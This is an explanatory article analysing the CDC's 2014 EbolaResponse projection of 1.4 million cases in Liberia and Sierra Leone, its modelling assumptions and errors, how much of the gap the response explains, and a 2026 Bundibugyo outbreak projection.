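# The CDC's 2014 projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases: failed forecast or successful warning?

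## What did the CDC project in 2014, and how did it reach 1.4 million?

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. In it, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues calculated that if the response did not grow and people did not change their behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported cases. The West African epidemic ended in 2016. The World Health Organization (2016) put the final count at 28,616 cases across Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

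One reading of that gap is that the CDC made a bad forecast, as many other modellers did. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien and colleagues) reviewed 66 published modelling studies and found that most forecasts were far above the actual number of cases. The other reading is that governments and communities acted on the CDC's warning, and the projected cases never occurred.

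The second reading relies on the preparedness paradox, in which preparation prevents a harm and the absence of harm then makes the preparation look unnecessary and the warning look wrong. Juliette Kayyem, who wrote a book on disaster preparedness, gives the year 2000 computer bug as an example in KUNC's *The Devil Never Sleeps makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022), a radio interview. Engineers fixed the computers, nothing happened on 1 January, and people now often describe the effort as an overreaction. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls the same thing the prophet's paradox in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025). In his example, a critic cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as exaggeration, although an international treaty to cut ozone-depleting chemicals was one reason the harm did not arrive. The paradox can't be used to identify which warnings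 were sound, because a needless alarm also ends with nothing happening.

### Projection and forecast

How to judge the 1.4 million figure depends largely on whether it was a forecast or a projection. A forecast estimates what will happen, all things considered, including how people respond, while a projection estimates what will happen if stated assumptions hold. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) describes forecasts as unconditional predictions and scenario projections as conditional ones, and adds that modellers who make projections usually don't assign probabilities to the conditions. At a workshop summarised in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the epidemiologist Marc Baguelin defined a projection more narrowly, as extrapolating the current situation with all conditions held constant.

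The 550,000 fits even the narrow definition. It is the August 2014 epidemic carried forward to January with nothing changed.

In practice, the distinction becomes less clear once people act on the number. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* describes an example from Covid-19. Imperial College projected that millions would die in the US and UK without social distancing. Both governments then took significant action, and the epidemic's actual course diverged from the worst-case projection.

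### The epidemic at the end of August 2014

Ebola spreads through direct contact with the blood, bodily fluids or tissues of infected people or animals, and at the time there was no cure and no preventive vaccine (USAID, 2015). Burials can spread the disease because the amount of virus in a fatal case keeps rising until death, and the body stays highly contagious. Meltzer and colleagues describe a traditional funeral in northern Uganda, where an aunt washes and dresses the body, and family members wash their hands in a common bowl and touch the dead person's face. Customs vary by region, but CDC's *Fact Sheet* on the model lists traditional burials and contact with sick people who had not been isolated as the two ways healthy West Africans were catching the disease.

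The outbreak's first patient, in December 2013, was an 18-month-old boy in a Guinean village. By July 2014, the virus had reached the capitals of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, according to CDC's *2014-2016 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*. Earlier outbreaks had mostly stayed in isolated rural areas. WHO had counted 3,685 cases and 1,841 deaths by 31 August, according to Infection Control Today's *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in West Africa* (2014). Liberia and Sierra Leone had 2,914 of the cases. Cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. Some patients in Liberia could not get into an Ebola treatment unit (ETU), a facility that isolates and treats Ebola patients.

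The projection excludes Guinea, which had 771 cases. Guinea's cases had come in three separate waves, and CDC director Tom Frieden said on a press call that nobody could build a valid model of such a saw-toothed curve (CDC, 2014).

### How EbolaResponse worked

The CDC set up a modelling group on 4 August 2014. Its first job was to estimate how many cases to expect, and what resources they would require, with and without isolation, treatment and safe burials. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues recall in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that the group typically had a week or less to answer a question. To make these estimates, it built EbolaResponse, an Excel spreadsheet that the CDC put online so that planners could enter their own data.

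The spreadsheet calculates the epidemic's course one day at a time. Each person is susceptible, infected, incubating, infectious or recovered, and can only move through those states in order. The Liberian version starts on 3 March 2014 with nine infections in a population of 4,294,000, and the Sierra Leonean version starts on 27 May with 30 infections in a population of 6,092,000.

Incubation lasts 6.3 days on average, but for about one patient in a hundred it lasts 21 days or more. The patient is then infectious for six days, including any time before a traditional burial. The risk of passing on the virus is the same on each of the six days, but it depends heavily on where the patient is.

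| Patient category | People infected per day | Over six days |
|---|---|---|
| In an ETU or other hospital | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| At home or in the community, with reduced risk and safe burial | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| At home with no effective isolation | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Patients in the first two rows are in effective isolation, meaning that each infects fewer than one other person on average. The third row drives the epidemic. In late August, the CDC's scenario for Liberia has 10% of patients in the first row and 8% in the second, which leaves 82% in the third. The average patient therefore infects

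0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5 people.

*Measuring the Impact of Ebola*, an analysis from that autumn by the US health policy organisation KFF, cites a WHO estimate for Liberia of 1.51 new cases per case, so the spreadsheet's figure was not unusual. With roughly ten days between one infection and the next, 1.5 new cases per case means that cases double about every 17 days, which is within the range the CDC saw in the reported data.

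Nobody had measured these risks in Liberia or Sierra Leone. Meltzer and colleagues had figures from two older outbreaks, and those disagreed wildly: an unisolated patient infected 1.8 others in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1995 and 0.1 in Uganda in 2000, with wide uncertainty around both. So the modellers worked backwards. They adjusted three sets of inputs until the curve lay on top of the reported cases:

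- the share of patients in each category, which could change every 30 days
- the daily risk of transmission in each category
- the number of imported cases, added every ten days, to stand for infected travellers and for patients with no known contact (80 in all for Liberia, 25 for Sierra Leone)

The modellers judged by eye how well the spreadsheet matched reported cases. For 28 August it gave 1,552 cases in Liberia against 1,550 reported, and 1,112 in Sierra Leone against 1,117. A close fit is not hard to get with that many adjustable inputs. The next batch of reports, about two weeks later, was a better test because the modellers had not used it in the fitting. The spreadsheet was 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone.

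The January figure also depends on how the spreadsheet slows growth. It multiplies each day's new infections by the share of the population not yet infected. Meltzer and colleagues note that this has little effect until 40% to 50% of people have caught the virus. Below that level, growth continues if the user doesn't change the patient shares.

### From 8,000 cases to 1.4 million

The spreadsheet projected about 8,000 reported cases in the two countries by 30 September, some 6,000 of them in Liberia, and 550,000 by 20 January. That is about a 69-fold increase in 112 days, or one doubling every 18 days.

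The CDC's summary figure was a doubling "approximately every 20 days", but the projected 550,000 cases by 20 January required slightly faster growth. At exactly 20 days, 8,000 cases would have become about 390,000. The combined growth rate rises over time because Liberia's cases double faster and make up a growing share of the total. If Sierra Leone's roughly 2,000 cases had kept doubling every 30 to 40 days, they would have reached between 14,000 and 27,000 by 20 January, so nearly all the rest of the 550,000 must be Liberian.

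The projection reached 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases, which was based on hospital beds in use. Everyone involved believed that the official counts missed many cases, and WHO thought the true number was two to four times higher. To get a single correction factor, Meltzer and colleagues calculated how many beds the reported cases should have filled. Their spreadsheet assumes that patients who go straight to an Ebola treatment unit stay 12 days, that half of those isolated at home or in the community are eventually admitted for seven days, and that 30% of those not isolated arrive late in their illness and stay four days. By this calculation, Liberia's reported cases should have filled 143 beds on 28 August. Experts who knew which units were running estimated that 320 were in use, which implied that the official count was too low.

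The ratio of 320 to 143 is 2.2. Meltzer and colleagues give the factor as approximately 2.5 and do not show how they got from one figure to the other. When they refitted the spreadsheet to 2.5 times the reported cases, it produced 367 occupied beds, somewhat more than the experts' 320. The comparison covers one country on one day, but the CDC applied the factor to both countries and to every date up to January. CDC's *Questions and Answers* on the paper explains that the factor means there were 1.5 unreported cases for every reported one.

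Multiplying 550,000 by 2.5 gives 1.375 million. The published 1.4 million differs slightly because it comes from the refitted spreadsheet. The published figure is about 13% of the 10.4 million people in the two countries.

### The other scenario

The same paper contains a projection in which the epidemic nearly ends by the same date. In this scenario Liberia starts moving patients into isolation on 24 August. The share in ETUs goes from 10% to 25% within about a month, and the share isolated at home or in the community climbs from 8% to 45% by 22 December. By then 70% of patients are in effective isolation, and the arithmetic from before becomes

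0.25 × 0.12 + 0.45 × 0.18 + 0.30 × 1.8 ≈ 0.65.

Each patient now infects fewer than one other, so the epidemic shrinks, about as fast as it had grown, since 0.65 is close to the inverse of 1.5. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that ending the epidemic required isolating roughly 70% of patients. By their own risk figures, cases would stop growing once a little under half were isolated, and isolating 70% would make them fall quickly. Another set of model runs estimated how much worse the epidemic would be if the response started late.

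Foreign governments had already promised help when the paper came out, and it ends by noting that the higher projections become "very unlikely" as they deliver it. On a press call on 23 September, the day of publication, Frieden told reporters that the figures rested on August data, that the response had grown since, and that he was confident the worst projections would not come true. A Scripps News reporter asked why, in that case, the CDC had published them. Frieden answered that part of the point of projecting what might happen without urgent action was to make sure that it didn't happen.

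So the agency published a numerical projection but also forecast that it would not come true. It never said how many cases it did expect. When another reporter asked for an estimate that took the relief effort into account, Frieden gave none.

The CDC's inconsistent terms made the numbers harder to interpret. Frieden told one questioner "These are not projections", meaning that they were scenarios, but he had called them "projections" a few minutes earlier. The paper uses "estimates", "projections" and "forecasts". The modellers later called the numbers a worst-case scenario, although conditions could have become worse than they were in August. National Geographic (2014) reported that day that officials had "predicted" the range, but it did include the no-change condition.

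### Comparing like with like

The 1.4 million projection and the 28,600 cases people usually compare it with count different things, so the ratio of nearly 50 between them is misleading. The projection covers two countries up to 20 January 2015 and includes unreported cases, while the 28,600 figure covers only reported cases, in three countries, into 2016.

WHO's count of 21 January 2015 is a better comparison. USAID's fact sheet of that day lists 8,478 cases in Liberia and 10,340 in Sierra Leone, a total of 18,818, and Medical Xpress' *UN reports significant drop in Ebola cases* (2015) dates the data to 18 January. A week later, WHO's *Ebola Situation Report* (2015) listed 19,140 cases for the two countries, so the figure for 20 January must have been about 18,900.

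| Cases | Liberia and Sierra Leone | With Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| CDC projection for 20 January 2015, reported | 550,000 | not modelled |
| CDC projection for 20 January 2015, corrected | 1.4 million | not modelled |
| WHO count to 18 January 2015 | 18,818 | 21,689 |
| WHO final count, 2016 | 24,802 | 28,616 |

The CDC projected about 550,000 reported cases, and about 19,000 were reported, so the projection was too high by a factor of 29. The 1.4 million figure includes a 2.5-fold correction for unreported cases. Applying the same correction to the actual count gives about 47,000, which leaves the ratio nearly unchanged. Based on the rough split by country above, nearly all of the error was in Liberia. Sierra Leone's 10,340 cases were not far below the 14,000 that its slower doubling time implied.

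A factor of 29 is still enormous, but it does not yet show that the model was wrong. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split any such gap into two parts. Write C for the counterfactual, here the number of cases that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have reported by 20 January had conditions really stayed as they were in August. Then

550,000 − 19,000 = (550,000 − C) + (C − 19,000).

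The first bracket is the model's error, and the second is the effect of actual conditions differing from the scenario. If C was near 550,000, the projection was accurate for its scenario and changed conditions account for the gap. If C was 50,000, the projection was far too high even for that scenario, though a good deal of harm was still averted. Nobody observed C, and the counts in the table are compatible with either value. Even a large second bracket would not show what changed the conditions, since Liberians might have altered how they nursed and buried people without any projection.

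## How much of the gap came from errors in the forecast?

The January figure can't be tested directly, because it assumed that conditions would stay as they were in August, and they changed. The CDC paper's estimate for 30 September is easier to test, because the paper had come out only a week earlier and foreign help can have had little effect by then. WHO's *Ebola Response Roadmap Situation Report* (2014) of 29 October shows that even four weeks later, only 22% of the planned treatment-centre beds were open.

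The CDC's September estimate was 8,000 reported cases, or 21,000 including unreported ones. No count exists to compare with the 21,000. For reported cases, WHO's *Ebola Response Roadmap Update* (2014) lists 3,834 in Liberia up to 30 September and 2,437 in Sierra Leone up to 1 October. The total is 6,271, so the CDC's estimate was 28% too high. It included about 6,000 cases in Liberia, 56% above the count, which leaves about 2,000 for Sierra Leone, 18% below the count. When the CDC checked its spreadsheet earlier in the month, the estimates were also too high for Liberia and too low for Sierra Leone, but by less than 10%. When an error grows this quickly, the model's growth rate is usually wrong.

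WHO's report of 29 October added 3,792 cases to the epidemic's total after a fuller check of patient databases. These cases dated from every stage of the epidemic. WHO gave no revised figure for 30 September, but it listed the cases from the previous 21 days, and subtracting those from the new totals gives a rough count for early October.

| Reported cases | CDC estimate for 30 September | WHO count at the time | Implied by WHO's October revision |
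|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 6,000 | 3,834 | about 5,670 (4 October) |
| Sierra Leone | 2,000 | 2,437 | about 3,800 (6 October) |
| Together | 8,000 | 6,271 | about 9,470 |

At the CDC's growth rate, its estimate of 8,000 cases would have risen to about 9,500 five days later, so the estimate looks very accurate when compared with the revised figures.

That match is probably a coincidence, because the CDC had fitted its spreadsheet to the unrevised August counts. If some of the missing cases dated from before September, the starting point was too low, and the spreadsheet reached the right total with the wrong growth rate. Its estimate was also still too high for Liberia and much too low for Sierra Leone, and these errors offset each other in the total. *Epidemiological update* (2014), from the European Union's disease control agency (ECDC), reports that WHO removed 476 cases from Sierra Leone's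 total a week later.

On either count, the combined estimate was within about 30% a month after the last data. Nearly all of the 29-fold gap opened later.

### Nearly five months of constant growth

Liberia's reported cases doubled about every 25 days between 28 August and 30 September, according to the counts available at the time. The CDC had put the doubling time at 15 to 20 days. WHO's response team published an estimate of 23.6 days on the day the CDC's paper came out, as ECDC reported in October.

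A difference of about a week in doubling time greatly changes the number of cases by January. If cases in each country had kept growing at the rate reported in September, the two countries would have reached about 115,000 cases by 20 January, roughly a fifth of the projected 550,000. The 29-fold gap then splits into a factor of nearly five from the growth rate and about six from whatever slowed the epidemic after September. This split is rough, because laboratories and treatment centres were overwhelmed in September and the counts may understate how fast the epidemic was growing. And if Liberians had already begun to change their behaviour, part of the factor of five came from the changed conditions rather than the model.

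The length of the forecast made any such error worse. The last data came from 28 and 29 August, 145 days before 20 January. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that "shorter durations such as 3 months might be more appropriate", because people might spontaneously change their contacts or burials. Their growth rate gives about 70,000 cases by late November, three months after the last data. So about seven-eighths of the 550,000 came from the weeks beyond the three months they suggested.

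There is also reason to doubt that growth would have stayed exponential even without foreign help. In *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) found that district-level outbreaks typically grew more slowly than exponentially, even in the first few generations of infection. More than 70% of transmission can occur among immediate and extended family. Relatives infected at home share many of the same contacts, so the virus soon has fewer new people to infect. EbolaResponse assumes that the whole population mixes together, so each patient in the model continues to meet mostly uninfected people until much of the country has caught the virus.

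This pattern didn't show in national totals, which combined local outbreaks that started at different times. The CDC's modellers had some excuse for missing it, because district data became public only in November 2014. They had less excuse for overlooking earlier outbreaks in the Congo and Uganda, where growth had levelled off within three or four generations of transmission. In Gueckedou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large intervention. Chowell and colleagues attribute this to clustering and to people changing their behaviour, but the case data can't separate the two.

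Other modellers allowed for changes in behaviour. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* describes a model in which the rates of hospitalisation, safe burial and infection among health workers vary over time, and contrasts it with the CDC's on this point. Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014), in *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, limited their forecasts to six weeks and updated them weekly. By the end of October they saw some evidence of slowing in Liberia. WHO's report of 29 October suggests that weekly cases around Monrovia had stopped rising in mid-September, before the CDC published, although WHO was not sure that the decline was real.

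This was much harder to see at the time. *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak* (Althaus, 2014), published on 2 September, found no sign that transmission in Liberia had fallen by the end of August. It estimated that each patient in Sierra Leone might have been infecting only about one other by July, which would mean that the epidemic there had nearly stopped growing. Sierra Leone's reported cases then rose ninefold by January, so a forecast that assumed a slowdown could also have been wrong.

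Chowell and colleagues concluded that most models of the epidemic overestimated its peak and final size, partly because they left out clustering and people's reactions. They recommend treating projections more than a few weeks ahead as evaluations of scenarios. The CDC's error was therefore common, though the projection's long horizon made the result unusually large.

### The correction factor

The 2.5-fold correction for unreported cases does little to explain the 29-fold gap, which is between projected and actual reported cases. But the correction raised the projection from 550,000 to the 1.4 million that people remember, and the evidence for it was weak.

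The bed comparison behind the underreporting factor depended on assumptions about how long patients stay, which Meltzer and colleagues adapted from an outbreak in one Ugandan district. If Liberian patients had stayed twice as long as assumed, reported cases alone would have filled nearly 290 of the 320 beds in use, and almost all of the apparent underreporting would have disappeared. The factor could also have been too low, because full units turned patients away and those patients were not in the bed count. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged that problem and warned that the factor could change substantially over time and between regions.

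In January 2015, after consulting experts in the affected countries, CDC lowered its correction factor for underreporting from 2.5 to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone and Guinea. With those values, the September projection would have been a little over 800,000 cases instead of 1.4 million. The new factors described conditions in January, when reporting had improved, so 2.5 may still have been right for August. But the change shows that it was unsafe to apply the August figure to every date up to January.

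### Missing uncertainty

The CDC published no error range for the growth of the epidemic. Its paper gave the uncorrected estimate of 550,000 cases and the corrected estimate of 1.4 million as the range of uncertainty, which did not allow for slower growth.

The way the modellers fitted the spreadsheet would have hidden the uncertainty anyway. EbolaResponse is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same curve, and the CDC fitted it to cumulative cases. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) tested that combination on artificial epidemics in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*. They generated 500 data sets at each of three levels of reporting noise, using a reproduction number (the average number of people each patient infects) that they had chosen. Then they fitted a deterministic model to each data set twice, once to weekly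 new cases and once to cumulative cases.

A deterministic model ignores chance in who infects whom, so the fitting procedure treats every departure from the curve as a counting error. It also assumes that these errors are independent, but in a running total, a miscount in the third week carries into every later week. Running totals also rise smoothly, which makes the fit look excellent. When King and colleagues fitted a model to running totals, intervals that should have contained the true reproduction number 99% of the time did so only about 25% of the time.

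This flaw explains why a close match with the August data was weak evidence that the CDC's projection for January would hold. It doesn't explain why the projection came out high, because the estimates were fairly accurate on average. In a deterministic model, uncertainty also grows too slowly as the forecast reaches further ahead, which matters a great deal over 145 days.

Published estimates for Sierra Leone show that a narrow interval can be misleading. Althaus estimated the reproduction number there at 2.53, with a 95% interval of 2.41 to 2.67. *Understanding Ebola*, a review of the epidemic, lists two other estimates, 2.02 and 1.4, both well below that interval. The lowest comes from a model with clustered social contacts, which the review describes as possibly the most accurate.

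### The no-change defence

The CDC's defenders can answer much of this by pointing out that the projection described what would happen if nothing changed. A great deal did change, so the January count cannot show that the projection was wrong. The CDC said at the time that it could not guarantee the estimates' accuracy and called them "a warning and a call to action". In their 2016 retrospective, Meltzer and colleagues also quote an assessment that the model's predictions closely matched the actual course of the epidemic once effective intervention had begun.

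The logic is sound, but the claim about a close match needs qualifying. In one of the paper's scenarios, Liberia begins to expand its treatment units on 23 September and has 70% of patients in them by late December. New reported cases in that scenario peak at 1,335 a day. A week at that rate would have exceeded the 8,478 cases that Liberia had reported in the whole epidemic by mid-January. Liberia actually reported 867 cases in the three weeks to 25 October.

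Isolation improved faster than in that scenario. The CDC's modellers later used figures of about 20% of Liberian patients in treatment units and 35% in safer community settings between 23 September and 31 October. With those shares, the spreadsheet gives about 0.9 new infections per patient, so the epidemic shrinks. The spreadsheet could therefore reproduce the decline with the right inputs, but the September paper did not contain them.

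The defence also covers only the changes that the condition rules out, such as new treatment units and safer burials. It doesn't excuse the lack of a lower bound, a horizon that the CDC's own modellers thought too long, or a model in which families and neighbourhoods never run out of new contacts. The condition itself was barely possible, because Liberians would have had to go on nursing and burying people as they did in August while more than a tenth of the population caught Ebola. A projection can be correct for such an unrealistic scenario and still be a poor guide to what would have happened without help.

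### The CDC's 2026 projection

The CDC published another set of Ebola projections on 5 June 2026, three weeks after the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a type of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine or drug. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) avoided several weaknesses of the 2014 projection.

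Each simulation starts with one person who catches the virus from an animal, and chance determines how many others each patient infects and when. The modellers kept only simulations in which the first death came by 24 April and total deaths reached an assumed number by 24 May. The real number was unknown, since the DRC had 10 confirmed deaths and 223 suspected ones, so they tried 50, 100 and 200. For each, they collected 500 matching simulations and ran them forward 90 days, to 22 August, assuming that 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of symptomatic patients go into isolation and that isolated patients infect nobody.

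These are the results for 50 deaths:

| Patients isolated | Simulations with 20,000 or more cases | Simulations with 4,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 1% | 3% |

In the simulations, 85% reached 10,000 cases with 20% isolation, compared with 6% at 70% isolation. The starting point also mattered. With 200 deaths by 24 May, 42% of simulations passed 10,000 cases even at 70% isolation.

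The model now projects three months ahead and gives a range of outcomes for each level of isolation. But it still leaves out changes in behaviour, as Mooring and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't say how likely each level of isolation was, so the CDC again published projections but no forecast.

*DRC Ebola outbreak update* (Herriman, 2026) reports health ministry figures of 5,584 confirmed cases and 2,680 deaths in the DRC by 23 August, a day after the projection's end date. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 5,794 cases for 26 August. Taken at face value, these counts are below 10,000 cases, as were the results of nearly all simulations with 70% isolation but only 15% of those with 20%. The deaths fit neither scenario well. With 70% isolation and 50 initial deaths, 90% of simulations stayed below 2,000 deaths, and with 20% isolation most passed 4,000. Moderate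 isolation would fit better, but so would poor isolation if people also avoided the sick.

The confirmed count is also a minimum. If there were 1.8 true cases for every confirmed one, the outbreak had already passed 10,000 cases. The CDC's 2014 correction factor of 2.5 would give about 14,000, and its later factor of 1.5 for Liberia would give about 8,400, so which scenario looks right depends on the factor used. The level of isolation is unknown too. WHO (2026) reported that 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks before mid-November occurred outside treatment centres, which suggests that many patients were never isolated, at least in that period. Without better figures for isolation and unconfirmed cases, we can't use the August count to confirm or refute the projection.

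The course of the DRC outbreak after August bears more directly on the old assumption of constant growth. Confirmed cases rose from 363 on 2 June to 5,584 on 23 August, doubling about every 21 days, close to the CDC's figure for West Africa in 2014. The next doubling took about 12 weeks. WHO reported 6,757 cases on 7 September and 11,613 on 17 November. Its latest count, on 2 December, was 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths, with transmission still high. The DRC has confirmed roughly 60 to 80 new cases a day since late August, so the outbreak has continued without accelerating.

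At the summer's growth rate, the outbreak would have reached about 160,000 confirmed cases by 2 December. The slowdown doesn't show how an epidemic would grow without a response, because responders were working throughout and wider testing may have exaggerated the early growth. Even so, assuming constant growth would have produced a case count 13 times too high within 101 days, while the outbreak was still uncontained.

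## Did the warning and the response prevent a far larger epidemic?

Martin Meltzer, who led the modelling behind the 1.4 million figure, said in Popular Science's *Why The Ebola Epidemic Is (So Far) Less Devastating Than Scientists Predicted*, "We knew, or we very much hoped that we would be wrong." In the same article, Colin Brown, an infectious disease researcher at King's College London, said that nobody knows what would have happened "if the world hadn't stepped up". Frieden told the Press Herald that he didn't think it was "possible to have exaggerated the risk the world faced" that autumn. Keiji Fukuda, then an assistant director-general of WHO, told the same paper that the estimate had spurred countries to do more. Lawrence Gostin, who directs a WHO collaborating centre on health law, also said in June 2026 that the 2014 projections had helped spur the response, according to NBC News'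 *Ebola outbreak in DR Congo could top 20,000 cases in worst case*.

These statements claim both that the response prevented a great many cases and that the published number caused the response. The response could have saved tens of thousands of people even if governments had decided on it before they saw the number.

### Cases averted in Liberia

In mid-July 2014 Liberia had two Ebola treatment units with 20 beds each. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* (Nyenswah, Kateh and colleagues, 2016) reports that by the end of the month the units were turning away patients, some of whom died in the streets. Over the following months the government and its foreign partners opened more units, sent out burial teams, trained health workers in infection control and recruited thousands of volunteers to explain the disease.

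Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, estimated how many cases isolation prevented between 23 September and 31 October. They fitted EbolaResponse to Liberia's case counts up to mid-November, and it matched them well with 20% of patients in Ebola treatment units and 35% in community care centres or similar settings. They then moved these patients into the group without effective isolation and reran the model.

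| Liberia, total cases by 31 October 2014 | Cases |
|---|---|
| CDC's no-change projection | about 23,000 |
| Model, nobody isolated after 23 September | about 15,300 |
| Model, ETUs but no community isolation | about 10,700 |
| Model, community isolation but no ETUs | about 8,500 |
| Model, fitted to what happened | 6,218 |
| Reported | 6,525 |

By this estimate, isolation prevented 9,097 cases in under six weeks. But the run with nobody isolated still ends about 7,700 cases below the original projection, even though that projection had 18% of Liberian patients in isolation. So nearly half of the October gap came from something other than isolation after 23 September. Either the epidemic had already slowed by then, or the CDC's growth rate was too high from the start.

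The 9,097 figure is weak evidence too, because nobody had counted the isolated patients. Washington and Meltzer chose the shares of patients in isolation that reproduced the slowdown, and they give no uncertainty range. Their spreadsheet has no separate input for people who stop touching the sick, so that change would appear as more isolation. Liberia planned more than 80 community care centres but fewer than ten ever operated, so much of the 35% probably reflects people avoiding contact with the sick and the work of burial teams.

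A separate model, presented in *Spatiotemporal spread of the 2014 outbreak of Ebola virus disease in Liberia*, supports the general conclusion. The paper attributes the epidemic's decline to treatment units, safe burials and household protection kits, but calls for better data on how those measures worked.

### Cases averted in Sierra Leone

The evidence is better for Sierra Leone, because there are records of when and where beds opened. In *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone*, Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues modelled 12 districts separately from June 2014 to February 2015. Their model lets community transmission in each district change over time, which captures safer burials and changed behaviour, and treats the new beds as a separate effect. With the added beds removed and everything else unchanged, the model produced 56,600 more cases (95% interval 48,300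 to 84,500). They estimated that opening the same beds four weeks earlier would have prevented another 12,500 cases.

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval because the estimate assumes that 60% of infected people were reported and sought treatment. At 40%, the number of cases averted falls to 29,200, and at 80% it rises to 148,000, because beds can only isolate people who seek treatment.

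Kucharski and colleagues also considered the CDC's no-change assumption, under which transmission would have stayed at its early level. In that case the number of cases averted would have been "extremely large", but they doubted that transmission would have stayed constant for so long. In past Ebola outbreaks people had changed their behaviour without outside help.

The estimate that the beds prevented 56,600 cases suggests that the CDC's projection was too low for Sierra Leone. If that figure includes unreported cases, and 60% of the total would have been reported, the country would have had about 44,000 reported cases by early February without the beds. The CDC's doubling times implied 14,000 to 27,000 by 20 January. So the beds may have prevented more cases in Sierra Leone than the CDC had projected there in total.

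### When Liberia's epidemic turned

Liberia's epidemic began to shrink at about the time the CDC published, and well before most of the American treatment units opened.

| 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Liberia declares a state of emergency |
| 17 August | Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) opens a large treatment unit in Monrovia |
| Late August | Cases start to fall in Lofa County |
| 15–21 September | Burial teams collect the most bodies in Monrovia's county |
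| 16 September | President Obama announces the US plan |
| 18 September | The UN Security Council passes a resolution on Ebola |
| 22–28 September | Admissions to treatment units peak in Monrovia's county |
| 23 September | The CDC publishes its projection |
| 10 November | The first US-built unit opens |
| After 22 December | Ten of the 11 units built by the US military open |

The best evidence on timing comes from Montserrado, the county that contains Monrovia and had about half of Liberia's cases. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) compared three sets of records there. Body collections peaked at 380 a week and fell to 160 by late October. Weekly admissions fell from 255 to about 70, even though there were now more beds than patients. Positive laboratory tests also fell. Since incubation and illness together last about 12 days, most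 people who died in the peak week would have caught the virus in the first ten days of September.

These records have gaps. Burial teams probably collected fewer than half of all bodies, and a shortage of beds had held down admissions in August and September. In their 2016 review, Nyenswah and colleagues put the national peak in early October. Even if cases peaked then, a paper published on 23 September could hardly have brought in enough foreign help in time to cause the decline.

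The American treatment units certainly came too late to prevent a far larger epidemic. Military Times' *U.S. opens new Ebola treatment unit in Liberia* (2014) reported that the first of 17 planned units opened on 10 November, when cases in Monrovia already appeared to be falling. Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients* reported that nine of the 11 units the military built treated no Ebola patients. The military deployment cost $360 million, not counting building and running the units. Francis Kateh, who helped lead the Liberian response, said he had known that most of the new units might never receive a patient, but "you couldn't put a stop to that process".

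Other foreign help arrived early enough to make a difference. MSF's unit in Monrovia opened in August with 120 beds and room to expand to 400. According to *Ebola Epidemic*, a report on Liberia from March to October 2014, the International Medical Corps opened a unit in Bong County on 15 September with help from Save the Children. Another 120-bed unit opened in Monrovia on 20 September. Across Montserrado, the number of beds rose from under 100 to over 500.

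Cases began falling even earlier in Lofa County, where Liberia's outbreak began. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* estimates that expanding the treatment centre at Foya from 10 beds to 100 cut by about two-thirds the onward transmission from patients admitted there. Without the expansion, the county's outbreak would have kept growing for weeks.

Liberians were also changing how they lived. The 2016 review describes people avoiding physical contact, travelling less and setting up chlorinated handwashing stations everywhere. People in Monrovia largely obeyed an order to cremate the dead, although cremation was taboo. In villages and city blocks, local leaders traced contacts, quarantined households and insisted on safe burials, usually after a neighbour had caught the virus. They were reacting to deaths they could see and didn't need the CDC's projection to prompt them.

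Kirsch, Moseson and colleagues concluded in *Impact of interventions and the incidence of ebola virus disease in Liberia* that behavioural changes of this kind drove much of the decline, and that international efforts came after the epidemic had turned. The second conclusion fits the American treatment units better than MSF's. The size of the behavioural effect is also unknown. The Economist's *Predictions with a purpose* noted in early 2015 that no big study had focused on changes in behaviour. Case counts alone can't separate the effect of a new treatment unit from the effect of a neighbourhood no longer washing its dead when both changes happen in the same weeks.

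### What the published figure changed

The US plan and the Security Council resolution both came before the CDC's paper, so the published figure can't have caused either decision. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014), which reported on the projection when it came out, already mentioned Obama's pledge of $763 million and 3,000 troops.

The CDC's unpublished modeling might have helped prevent a far larger epidemic by influencing the decision to increase aid. In their 2016 retrospective, Meltzer and colleagues say the agency was using models by early September 2014. They write that CDC leaders and US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid on the basis of "this information and other factors", including a UN document on needs. They do not identify a decision that would have been different without the models. They also report that donors provided $154.6 million,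 but they take that figure from a USAID fact sheet dated 17 September, before the CDC published its projection, so the publication could not have prompted that aid.

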